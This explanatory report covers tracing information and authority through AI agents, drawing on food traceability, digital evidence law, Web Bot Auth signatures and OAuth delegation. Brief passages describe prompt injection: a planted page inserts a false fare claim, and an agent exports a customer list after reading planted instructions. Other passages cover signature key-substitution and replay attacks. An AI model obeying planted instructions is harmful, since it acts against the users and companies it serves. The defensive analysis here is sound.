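Real blends can be much larger. In the inspector general's test, 15 of the 37 facilities that bought directly from farms mixed products from more than ten farms, and almost half of those 15 mixed products from 100 or more. A manager at a grain storage company estimated that contaminated grain from one farm could put millions of bags of flour at risk.

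Distribution centres receive pallets that contain several lots and mix them further on their shelves. Some say they would have to scan every case to know exactly which lots they had shipped. Companies want the FDA to let these centres instead record a "reasonable range" of codes that a shipment might contain. This could leave investigators with a long list, but they can shorten it by comparing several contaminated products.

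Suppose 30 lots are in circulation and one is contaminated. Each restaurant with sick customers has a delivery record listing three codes: the contaminated lot and two others chosen at random. One restaurant's record leaves two innocent lots under suspicion. With records from two restaurants, the average number of innocent lots that appear on both lists is

29 × (2/29)² ≈ 0.14,

and with three restaurants it falls to about 0.01. So a short range might do little harm in a large outbreak. But the calculation assumes that the wrong codes vary at random. If one distribution centre always keeps the same three lots together, it will list the same two innocent lots every time, and more cases will not help. The FDA has asked companies how many codes a range might need to include, and whether those codes would come from one packer or several.

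### Mangoes traced in seconds

A well-known experiment suggested that tracing could be almost instant. In 2016 Frank Yiannas, then head of food safety at Walmart, asked his staff to find out which farm a package of sliced mangoes had come from. They took 6 days, 18 hours and 26 minutes. Walmart and IBM then had companies in the supply chain put their records on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each block of entries includes a hash of the previous block. A search of the ledger found the source in 2.2 seconds.

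The 2.2 seconds was the time it took to look up records that suppliers had already entered in a common format. The companies in the pilot had agreed to take part, so the pilot did not test what happens when a company refuses or goes out of business. It also didn't compare the blockchain with an ordinary shared database, which could probably have returned the records just as quickly. The hashes can't show that an entry was true when someone typed it in, so if a packer had recorded the wrong farm, Walmart would have traced the food to that farm.

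### Horsemeat with beef papers

A fraud in Europe showed how far false records can spread. In January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland reported finding horse DNA in 10 of 27 beef burger products, including one with 29% horsemeat relative to its beef content. In February, tests found horsemeat in beef lasagne sold by Findus.

Romanian abattoirs had sold horsemeat, correctly labelled, to a trading company registered in Cyprus. The trader sold it to Spanghero, a French meat company. Spanghero supplied it as beef to Comigel, whose factory in Luxembourg made the lasagne. French investigators said Spanghero should have known what it was buying, because the trader's invoice carried the customs code for horsemeat. In 2019 a Paris court convicted the trader and a former Spanghero manager.

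From Spanghero onwards, each company could show who had supplied the meat and who had bought it. EU law had required those records since 2005, and once the authorities knew something was wrong, the records helped them reconstruct the route within days. But the records gave Comigel no reason to suspect the meat, because all its paperwork listed the meat as beef. Exposing the fraud required either testing the meat or comparing what Spanghero had bought with what it had sold. Spanghero held both sets of invoices but had a strong incentive not to show anyone else the mismatch.

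### When agents mix and pass on information

An AI agent transforms information when it summarises several documents, merges the results of several searches, or turns a request into instructions for another agent. Each output is new text, much as a blend of flour is a new lot. It can be traced back to its inputs only if the agent, or the software running it, records what they were.

Suppose the user in the flight example asks an agent to compare fares. The agent divides the work among five sub-agents, each of which uses five more, and each of those reads five web pages. One of the 125 pages falsely states that a business-class ticket is refundable, and the claim ends up in the final summary. If every agent has listed its inputs, someone can search those 125 pages for the false statement. If the five sub-agents in the middle saved only their finished summaries, the claim can't be traced back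 past them. A shared trace identifier could show that all these agents worked on the same task, but not which page led to which sentence.

A useful record of each output would therefore include a new identifier, the agent instance that produced it, and the identifiers of its inputs. It should also include a hash of each input, because a web page may change after the agent reads it. Software can record all this automatically, so the distribution centres' objection to scanning every case is weaker here. An objection that may be harder to answer is that a full list of inputs reveals a company's suppliers and its customers' requests.

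Instructions need the same treatment. If the booking agency's order to the airline named the user's order as its input, the airline would have a reference leading back to the request for a cheap fare.

Even a complete list of an agent's inputs would give an investigator less information than a food company's records can. A mill can record that 30% of its flour came from one farm, but no comparable figure shows how much each page influenced a summary. A single planted sentence can have more effect than thousands of ordinary words. Investigators also cannot count on the overlap between cases that narrows the search in a large outbreak, because a wrong ticket may be the only one of its kind.

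An agent's operator can also falsify the list, as Spanghero falsified its sales records. As one defence, both sides of each exchange can keep their own record. If the user's agent recorded sending an order for economy class and the agency's agent recorded receiving one for business class, either the order changed on the way or one of the records is wrong. The order's digital signature, if the agency kept it, would show which version the user's agent signed.

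## What makes a digital record reliable as evidence?

If two agents' records of the same order disagree, as they might in the flight example, a court will want to know whether anyone has altered either one. Forensic examiners can show almost beyond doubt that a file has not changed since they copied it. It is much harder to show that the file was accurate when a person or program wrote it, and some of the worst miscarriages of justice in recent decades came from records that were false from the start.

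### From the server to the courtroom

The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) divides the handling of digital evidence into identification, collection, acquisition and preservation. Identification means working out which devices and accounts hold relevant data and which data will disappear soonest. For example, a server may overwrite its logs every 30 days. Collection means taking away the device itself. Acquisition means copying the data, which is often the only option when it is stored on a cloud company's servers beside other customers' files. Preservation means protecting the evidence from loss or change for as long as anyone may need it.

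When copying data, the examiner computes hashes of the source and the copy. If they match, the copy is exact. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) recommends making this comparison and using a write blocker, which lets an examiner read a disk without altering it. The examiner then stores one copy securely and analyses another. Everyone who takes over the evidence signs for it and notes the time. Whoever analyses it or brings it to court computes the hash again.

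Suppose the user disputes the business-class ticket, and an examiner named Ito copies the agency's log. To keep the numbers small, we'll assume the log contains only the word BUSINESS and everyone uses the toy hash, which gives 9 for BUSINESS and 24 for ECONOMY.

| Date | Who | What happened | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:04 | The agency's software | Wrote the order in the log | None |
| 3 March to 2 April | The agency | Kept the log on its own server | None |
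| 2 April, 14:00 | Ito | Copied the log | 9 |
| 2 April, 16:30 | Osei, evidence clerk | Received the sealed drive from Ito | 9 |
| 9 June, 09:15 | Varga, expert witness | Checked the copy before analysing it | 9 |

The matching hashes show that Varga opened the same file in June that Ito copied in April. If someone had changed BUSINESS to ECONOMY in between, Varga's hash would have been 24. But nobody computed a hash in March. If an employee of the agency changed ECONOMY to BUSINESS on 20 March, Ito copied the altered word, and every line of the custody record is still correct. A bug could also have caused the software to write the wrong word on 3 March. A SHA-256 hash first computed in April would not reveal either error.

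### What American courts require

US federal courts require little evidence to show that a record is genuine. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. For example, an employee of the agency could testify that she exported the file from the booking system. For machines, Rule 901(b)(9) gives the example of a party describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result.

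Since December 2017, a party has been able to authenticate a digital record with a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, usually verified by a matching hash. Ito could certify under 902(14) that her copy matches the agency's file, and the agency's engineer could certify under 902(13) how the system produced that file.

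An authenticated log could still be wrong. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability, so the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction by mentioning accuracy in a rule about authenticity. But abolishing that rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate, according to a memo to the committee discussed in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

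The rule against hearsay may also exclude a record. It generally bars out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for records that a business routinely makes and keeps, if someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time. The other side can defeat the exception by showing that the source or the circumstances are untrustworthy. A clerk's note that a customer wanted business class would need this exception, but a server's automatic record of an incoming request often does not, because many courts hold that only a person can make a statement.

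Gaps in a custody record seldom keep evidence out of court. In *Melendez-Diaz v Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court repeated that such gaps normally affect how much weight the evidence deserves rather than whether a jury may see it. If nobody could say where Ito's drive was for a week in May, a judge would probably still admit the log, and the opposing lawyer would tell the jury about the gap. A missing week matters less for a file than for a bag of white powder, because Varga can recompute the file's hash and compare it with the one from April.

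### A stalled rule for AI evidence

The committee has spent three years on AI-generated evidence. It worries about witnesses who present a program's conclusion without understanding the program, such as someone who runs a facial recognition search and reports the match. A human expert who gave the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. Proposed Rule 707, released for public comment in August 2025, would have applied those standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert.

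Most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence this way, especially in criminal cases. The committee redrafted the rule to cover only AI and to require notice to the other side and, except in unusual cases, an expert. On 7 May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule.

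The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

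The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to AI, according to the abstract of his forthcoming article, which Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Witnesses generally cannot testify about what another person told them, and Bellin would apply the same restriction, with its exceptions, to what an AI told them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considers hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for it is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin relies more on the exceptions, which he thinks already give courts a good way to sort AI evidence.

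Bellin and the committee are mainly concerned with what an AI concludes, but an agent's log is mostly a list of what it did. A line recording that an agent sent an order at 10:04 is not an expert opinion, so draft Rule 707 would probably not apply, even though an AI chose to send the order. If the agent later wrote that it had picked business class because economy was sold out, Bellin's proposal could make that explanation hearsay. If a company had an AI read 40,000 lines of logs and name the agent at fault, draft Rule 707 probably would apply, because the result would be much like an expert's opinion.

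The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for fabricated evidence. Anyone who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee has found few cases of this kind, and only 15 respondents to a survey of federal judges had dealt with deepfakes. The draft covers AI-generated text, so it would apply to a log that a chatbot invented but not to one that an engineer altered by hand.

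### Trusting the computer at the Post Office

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted 736 subpostmasters over 15 years, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. The total number of people convicted, including in cases brought by other prosecutors, is usually put at more than 900.

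In many of these cases no money was missing. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, sometimes in a way that made it look as if the subpostmaster had entered the transaction. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in a single Act.

The law had made the records hard to challenge. Before 2000, anyone who relied on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Parliament repealed that requirement on the Law Commission's advice, and a common-law presumption replaced it. Under the classic version, given in Green's *Computer says guilty* (2023), courts presume that mechanical instruments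 were in order unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A defendant who can show that the software may have malfunctioned shifts the burden of proof back to the prosecution. But subpostmasters could see only their own branch's figures, while Fujitsu held Horizon's code and the records of its known faults. Hamilton, a subpostmaster whose conviction was overturned, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working. A perfect custody record would not have helped her, because Horizon's data could reach the court unchanged after Fujitsu extracted it and still contain a false shortfall.

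The Ministry of Justice sought views on reform between January and April 2025. It wanted any new rule to cover records generated by software, including AI, and to exclude material that a device merely captures, such as photographs, breathalyser readouts and messages between people. It is unclear whether such a rule would cover an agent's log. A message from one agent to another resembles an email, but software wrote it and neither party is a person.

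In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed using the Victims and Courts Bill to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly. One member called it "inaccurate, unsafe and far from future-proof" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Ministers had resisted earlier attempts, arguing that almost all criminal cases rely to some extent on computer evidence, so a change could impede prosecutors (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). By March, the discussion had moved to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. In Parallel Parliament's record of that debate, one speaker complained that changing the rules would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a faulty system without proper access to it.

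An operator that relied on its agent's log in an English criminal court could benefit from the same presumption. The user might then have to find a fault in software that only the operator can inspect.

### A chemist who skipped the tests

Annie Dookhan worked from 2003 to 2012 at a Massachusetts state laboratory that analysed suspected drugs for the police. She reported results for samples she had only looked at, and she added drugs to some samples to make them test positive. In June 2011 she took 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out, then forged entries in the logbook to cover it up. She pleaded guilty in 2013 and was sentenced to three to five years in prison. In April 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases that had depended on her work.

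Horizon's errors came from software, whereas Dookhan lied, and custody procedures depend on the honesty of people in her position. A sealed bag with a signature for every transfer can show that a sample reached her bench, but not that she tested it. Her forged entries also made the custody record unreliable. A second test offered limited protection, because another chemist would have got the same false result from a sample she had already contaminated.

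*Melendez-Diaz* involved certificates from analysts at the same laboratory. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use such certificates without giving the defendant a chance to question the analysts. Dookhan then testified in many trials, but cross-examination did not expose her. A better clue was that she reported several times as many tests as her colleagues, which supervisors could see only by comparing her output with theirs.

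### Weighing an agent's log

A court that receives an agent's log should ask who or what wrote each part of it. The software around a model can record every outgoing request, whether or not the model mentions it. The model may also write a summary of its work, which can be wrong like any other model output. If the summary describes a request for an economy fare but the software recorded a request for business class, the software's record is better evidence of what the agent sent.

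The operator usually keeps the log and is often a party to the dispute. In Ito's case, the agency had sole control of the file for 30 days before anyone computed a hash. If the agency had given an outsider a hash of the log every hour, it would have had at most an hour to alter a new entry undetected.

An independent copy is more useful if it comes from a separate observation. Unlike the agency's nightly backup of its log, the airline's own record of the order will not repeat a false entry in that log.

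Such copies may no longer exist when someone needs them. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The case was about copyright and a chatbot, but a user in a dispute over an agent would have the same reason to quickly ask a model vendor to preserve its logs.

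Investigators can also run the agent again. In its notes on draft Rule 707, the committee tells courts to consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Reproducing an agent's output requires the same model version, settings and instructions, and saved copies of every web page and reply it received. Even then the agent may act differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Investigators therefore need many reruns to estimate how often the agent takes a given action.

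Suppose the agency says the user asked for business class, and the user says she asked for the cheapest fare. An expert runs the agency's agent 200 times on each request. It books business class 196 times (98%) when asked for business class and 4 times (2%) when asked for the cheapest fare. The agency's story might seem 49 times as likely as the user's. But if only 200 of every 10,000 customers ask for business class, the agent will book it correctly for

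200 × 0.98 = 196

of them, and by mistake for

9,800 × 0.02 = 196

of the customers who wanted the cheapest fare. Without other evidence, a business-class ticket is equally likely to be a correct booking or a mistake. The reruns would be much stronger evidence against an operator who claimed that its agent never makes this mistake, since the expert saw it happen four times.

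## How can a website verify whose agent is calling?

A website has a fraction of a second to decide whether to answer a request, and it may know nothing about the sender except an internet address and whatever the sender says about itself. The main proposed improvement is for agents to sign their web requests. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta already sign some of their agents' requests, but the signatures identify the service behind an agent rather than the person using it.

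### What an identifier can name

When a user's agent searches an airline's website for a cheap fare, an identifier on its requests could name the product (say, TravelHelper 2.0), the instance working on this trip, the operator or the user. The airline needs the product's name to apply one rule to every copy. If one copy gets stuck and repeats the same search all night, an instance identifier lets the airline block only that copy. The airline needs the operator's name to complain and the passenger's name to issue a ticket.

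*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. Chan and colleagues compared these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its ID to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues thought IDs most worthwhile where AI systems could have large effects, for example by moving money or contacting people. *Visibility into AI Agents*, which Chan also led, covers identifiers along with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

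Since then, engineers have made more progress on naming services than on naming instances. The best-known scheme for the open web is Web Bot Auth, proposed in May 2025 by Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for many websites. An IETF working group is turning it into a standard. Under its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the group is also meant to standardize a way to give websites more information about a bot, similar to the attached information that Chan and colleagues wanted.

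### Names that anyone can copy

Most software that fetches web pages sends a *user-agent string*, a line of text naming the software. Anyone can write anything there, so a fraudster's script can send the name TravelHelper 2.0. Honest agents also have a reason not to give their own names. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the working group's current draft, notes that an agent driving an ordinary browser may present itself as that browser so that pages display properly.

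Internet addresses are harder to fake, but a website can learn little from one about who is using it. Many operators rent servers from cloud companies, which own the addresses and reassign them when a customer leaves. An airline that put an address on its list of allowed visitors in January could be admitting a different company in March. Operators can buy their own blocks of addresses, but these are expensive and may have a bad reputation because of a previous owner.

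An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each website. But if a thousand agent services each visited a million websites, they would need a billion passwords. With public keys, each service can publish a single set of keys that all websites can use.

### Signing a request

Under Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes its public key in a *directory*, a short file at a fixed location on a website it controls. The agent then signs each request with the matching secret key and adds three lines, called headers, that let the receiving site check the signature. The table shows the parts of a request for an airline's economy fares.

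| Part of the request | Meaning | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /fares/economy` | Asks for the page of economy fares | No |
| `Host: airline.example` | The website that should answer | Yes |
| `User-Agent: TravelHelper/2.0` | The software's name for itself | No |
| `Signature-Agent: sig="assistant.example"` | Where to find the operator's public keys | Yes |
| `Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig")` | Lists what the agent signed: the website's name ("authority") and the header above | Yes |
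| `created=1772532240; expires=1772532300` | Makes the signature valid for one minute, from 10:04 on 3 March 2026 (times are in seconds since 1970) | Yes |
| `keyid="k7Qx..."` | A hash of the public key to use | Yes |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The purpose of the signature | Yes |
| `Signature: sig=:mP3v...:` | The signature | It is the signature |

The table shortens long values, and a real Signature-Agent header contains a full https address. The times, key hash and tag belong to the Signature-Input header.

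To check the request, the airline's server fetches the directory that the Signature-Agent header points to, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks the key whose hash matches the `keyid`, reassembles the signed parts of the request, and tests the signature against them. It also checks that the signature has not expired. If someone copied the request and sent it to a hotel's website, it would fail because the signed name would not match the hotel's.

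When the directory is offline, the server cannot tell whether a signature is valid. Meunier and Major recommend recording such a request as unverified rather than invalid and relying on other clues. They also point out that a server can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person using an ordinary browser.

The server has to be careful about where it learned each key. At a working group meeting in November 2025, according to minutes from the IETF (2025), Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can publish anyone's public key at their own address. A fraudster could exploit a careless server in a related way:

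1. The fraudster publishes a key at fraud.example and sends the airline a correctly signed request. The airline fetches the key and stores it.
2. The fraudster signs a second request with the same key, but names assistant.example in the Signature-Agent header.
3. If the airline looks up stored keys only by their hashes, it finds the fraudster's key, accepts the signature and attributes the request to the assistant company.

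The assistant company could not detect this, because the airline would never have fetched the company's directory. The draft therefore requires servers to store each key with the address it came from, and to match both.

### What the signature leaves open

By default, the signature covers the website's name but not the page or the request body, and the body would normally contain the booking order. If the booking agency's agent ordered economy class and someone changed ECONOMY to BUSINESS on the way, the signature would still be valid. Unlike the toy signature on the order itself, it could not settle the dispute over the ticket.

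An agent can choose to sign more of its request, including the page and a hash of the body. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body, and because agents would have to finish producing a body before sending any of it if they had to compute its hash first. Signing the full address can also cause problems if a system between the agent and the site reorders the search terms in it. These reasons make sense for crawlers, which mostly read, but an airline that takes orders from agents would be wise to require a signed hash of every order.

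The signature also does not identify the user. The working group's charter excludes authenticating end users, and the draft advises against tying a key to an individual because websites could then track that person. Proof that the user agreed to a purchase has to come from something else, such as a delegation token.

Sometimes a website cannot identify even the agent's operator. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs their browser traffic with Amazon's own key (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). A website can therefore tell that a request came from Amazon's service, but not which customer deployed the agent. Amazon plans to give customers separate keys, which would let websites tell them apart.

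If 10,000 people use the same assistant under a shared name and one of them abuses the airline's site, blocking the assistant's address also shuts out the other 9,999. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that in November 2026 Cloudflare began offering a "Hashed User ID", which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. This comes closer to the instance identifiers of 2024, though one account can run many instances. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to take such ideas to standards bodies, but it has not named the members.

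An operator can also make the right instance easier to find without revealing anything about the user. Each signature may include a *nonce*, the kind of fresh number used in replay protection. If the operator logs the nonce beside the session that produced it, the airline can quote the nonce in a complaint, and the operator can look up that session instead of searching everything its agents did at 10:04. The draft permits nonces but does not require them, and it includes no instruction to log them.

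### Copied requests and stolen keys

Encryption hides most web traffic from outsiders, so anyone who replays a signed request probably copied it from a leaked server log or a malicious system along the route. Because the default signature doesn't cover the requested page or the request body, the attacker can reuse the signature on a different request to the same website, such as a cancellation instead of a fare search.

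The expiry time limits the damage. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, whereas Cloudflare suggests about a minute. Someone who sends ten requests a second with a copied signature could make

10 × 86,400 = 864,000

requests in 24 hours, but only 600 in a minute. Signing the page as well would confine all of them to that page.

A website can also reject repeated nonces, but this is hard for a site with servers in many cities. If copies of one request reach servers in Frankfurt and Singapore at the same moment, both will accept them unless they share a record that updates before either one answers. Rijo reports that Cloudflare recommends such a short expiry time because it does not check for repeated nonces.

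Nonces do not stop a thief who has the secret key. The operator's only remedy is to remove the matching public key from its directory, but websites may keep using a saved copy that still lists it. Suppose the assistant company removes a stolen key at noon, but the airline fetched the directory at 11:59 and may keep its copy for 24 hours, as in the draft's example. The thief can keep impersonating the company at the airline until 11:59 the next day.

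A thief who knocks the directory offline might be able to use the stolen key for even longer. Meunier and Major tell websites not to discard stored keys just because a fetch fails, since otherwise a single outage would cancel an operator's keys everywhere. Storing keys for less time would cut off thieves sooner, but websites would have to fetch directories more often.

### Who signs and who checks

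OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the system experimental, and advises websites to keep using IP addresses as their main check. Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build payment schemes for agents based on the same system.

Meta quietly began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, which browses and shops from cloud servers and previously did not identify itself. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, noticed that Meta had been doing this since about 12 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). At the end of October, he was still seeing only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, but he gave no percentage.

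Nobody appears to have published the share of all agent traffic that carries a signature. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome measured a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026. With total traffic growing this fast, companies could sign many more requests each month without increasing the signed share.

Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites behind its network, but operators must register their directories with Cloudflare before it treats their traffic as verified. DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its own customers. Many other websites do little to screen bots. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome tried ten test bots on 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. The test did not measure signature checks,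 but a site that let all ten bots through probably isn't checking signatures either. DataDome sells bot protection, so it has an interest in such findings.

The formal standard is late. The IETF approved the working group's charter in October 2025, with target dates of April 2026 for sending the signing standard to the committee that approves IETF standards and August for the operational advice. Less than two weeks later, at the November meeting, three participants objected to the drafts and asked the group to define the problem first. The chairs skipped the detailed proposals. The group did not adopt the signing draft until 1 September 2026, and in early September the group's page still listed the original dates.

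At its July 2026 meeting, the working group set aside 40 minutes for the signing draft and 40 for a rival proposal, the IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), which would let a bot prove that it belongs to a group without revealing which member it is. Companies have already gone ahead with signatures. Cloudflare began accepting them in July 2025, more than a year before the working group adopted a draft.

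### Does a name help a website decide?

Some engineers doubt that websites need to know who is calling. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, Eric Rescorla, who later presented the anonymous proposal, argued at the November meeting that the group should protect sites from bots that generate heavy traffic rather than help sites single out particular bots. A hotel's own price checker, for example, may be welcome at ten searches an hour but a nuisance at ten thousand, even if it identifies itself the same way each time. Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, but its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes a similar point, that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans" and that websites need to know about behaviour and intent.

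The protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. Meunier and Major do not claim that a valid signature makes an agent harmless or its request authorised. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another.

Even so, a website can judge a visitor's behaviour over time only if it can recognise that visitor when it returns. At the November meeting, Martin Thomson described the problem as one of reputation and of being able to offer bots better service. A stable name also lets the airline complain to the operator, and block that name if the operator ignores the complaint.

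Suppose the airline allows an unfamiliar address 20 fare searches an hour and raises the limit to 2,000 after a month of good behaviour. An operator that misbehaves and loses its old address would need 100 new ones to get back to 2,000 searches an hour immediately. If each required a new domain name at $10 a year, the 100 addresses would cost $1,000. This might deter a casual abuser but not a profitable scraping business.

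The cost disappears if the airline counts every address separately, because the owner of one domain can create any number of subdomains for free, each with its own directory. The airline could instead apply one limit to the whole domain. But some hosting companies put thousands of unrelated customers on subdomains of the same domain, and those customers would have to share 20 searches an hour.

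## How can a person's authority be traced through several agents?

When the booking agency's agent contacts the airline, it can sign its web request to show that the request came from the agency's service. The airline still cannot tell whether a customer authorised the order, or whether another agent passed it to the agency. A standard format for recording this information has existed since 2020, and several groups are now adapting it to AI agents.

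### Acting as someone or acting for someone

When an agent logs in with its owner's password, the service sees only the owner. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020), an IETF standard, calls this kind of arrangement *impersonation*. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see both who is acting and for whom.

*Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026), a post on a security blog, gives the example of an employee's agent that reads a web page containing planted instructions and exports the company's customer list at 2 a.m. In the logs, this looks like a legitimate export by the employee herself. If the company had used delegation, the logs would show that an agent ran the export on her authority, and investigators would know to check what the agent had been reading.

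### A token for the flight

Most delegation schemes build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. If someone lets a travel app read their calendar, the calendar company's *authorization server* gives the app an *access token*, which the app sends with each request. The token can limit what the app may do (its *scope*), where and for how long. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares many of these tokens to cash, because a thief can often use a stolen one. Some systems tie the token to a secret key, so a thief would need both.

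Token exchange lets software trade one token for another that suits the next service. To record a delegation, the software submits a token for the user and a token for the agent that will act. The token server checks both and can issue a new token that identifies the user and the agent.

Suppose that the assistant company, the agency and the airline all trust one authorization server. The user authorises the assistant company's agent, which passes the booking to the agency's agent. The agency's agent then presents this token to the airline:

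```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "exp": 1772532540,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agency.example/booking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://assistant.example/travelhelper"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The first `sub` (subject) identifies the user, and `exp` makes the token expire at 10:09. Each `act` (actor) identifies an agent. The outer agent is making the current request, and the one nested inside it acted earlier. The server signs the whole token, so the agency cannot delete the assistant company's agent from it without invalidating the signature.

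Jones et al. require the airline to base its decision only on the token's top-level entries and the current actor. The airline may check whether the token permits bookings and whether the agency is one it does business with. The nested entry for the assistant company's agent is for information only. The airline would violate the standard by refusing the booking because of that entry, even if it had banned the assistant company. An investigator could later use the entry to find the assistant company.

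### What the token leaves out

The nested entries identify the agents but do not record what each one asked the next to do. The token above would look the same whether the assistant company's agent requested economy class or business class. The scope `flights:book` is also broad, covering both a $90 seat and a $9,000 one. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions.

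The token also does not show whether an actor is an AI agent or an ordinary program. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a standard way to label types of actor and to use the `act` entry consistently in different kinds of token. The 2020 standard does not specify whether a server should list an agent again each time that agent exchanges a token, so three entries could mean three agents or one.

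A more serious gap is that servers have no common rules for preserving and checking the chain, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. If a server leaves out the assistant company's agent when it issues the next token, the airline sees a shorter chain that looks complete. The paper proposes six versions of the chain, some of which disclose every actor and others only the current one. An agency might prefer the second kind if it does not want the airline to know where its customers come from.

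Exchanging a token does not tie the new token's validity to the old one's. If the user withdraws her permission at 10:05, the airline may keep accepting the agency's token until 10:09. With one-hour tokens, the delay could be much longer. If three agents each passed on the task just before its token expired, they could extend the user's permission to almost three hours, unless the server limited the total time.

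### Between companies and inside them

In practice, the three companies would probably each have their own authorization server. An IETF draft on *identity chaining* describes how to connect them. The agency's server gives the agency's agent a signed statement about the user. The agent takes this to the airline's server, which has agreed to trust the agency's server and issues its own token. The airline then relies on the agency to be truthful about the user, so a dishonest agency could make up a customer, much as the sellers of refilled HIV medicine made up earlier sales.

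After the order arrives, the airline's pricing, payment and ticketing systems need to identify whose order it is. Another IETF draft proposes *transaction tokens* for this. These are signed, last a few minutes at most, and carry a transaction number and details that stay fixed as the request moves through the company's systems. If the token contains ECONOMY when the order comes in, the ticketing system can reject a later instruction to issue a business-class ticket. The token would not help if the agency had changed the order before it reached the airline.

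An authorization server also has to verify that a request comes from the agency's agent. *Workload identity* systems such as SPIFFE check a running program, including where it runs, and give it a short-lived certificate instead of a permanent password. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) consider this the most mature part of agent identity, but they note that it authenticates "the container and not the content". The certificate shows that the genuine program sent the request, even if the program was following instructions it picked up along the way.

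The draft AIMS (Agent Identity Management System) combines workload identity with OAuth, so that an agent has its own identity and separate proof of whom it acts for. According to NHIMG's *AIMS and agent identity*, such a system has to preserve who authorised the delegation, what it allows and when it ends. AIMS is a proposal by individual engineers, not an adopted IETF standard. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security sections were still unwritten. They also found that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but no deployed standard verifies a chain of several delegations.

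### Turning a request into limits

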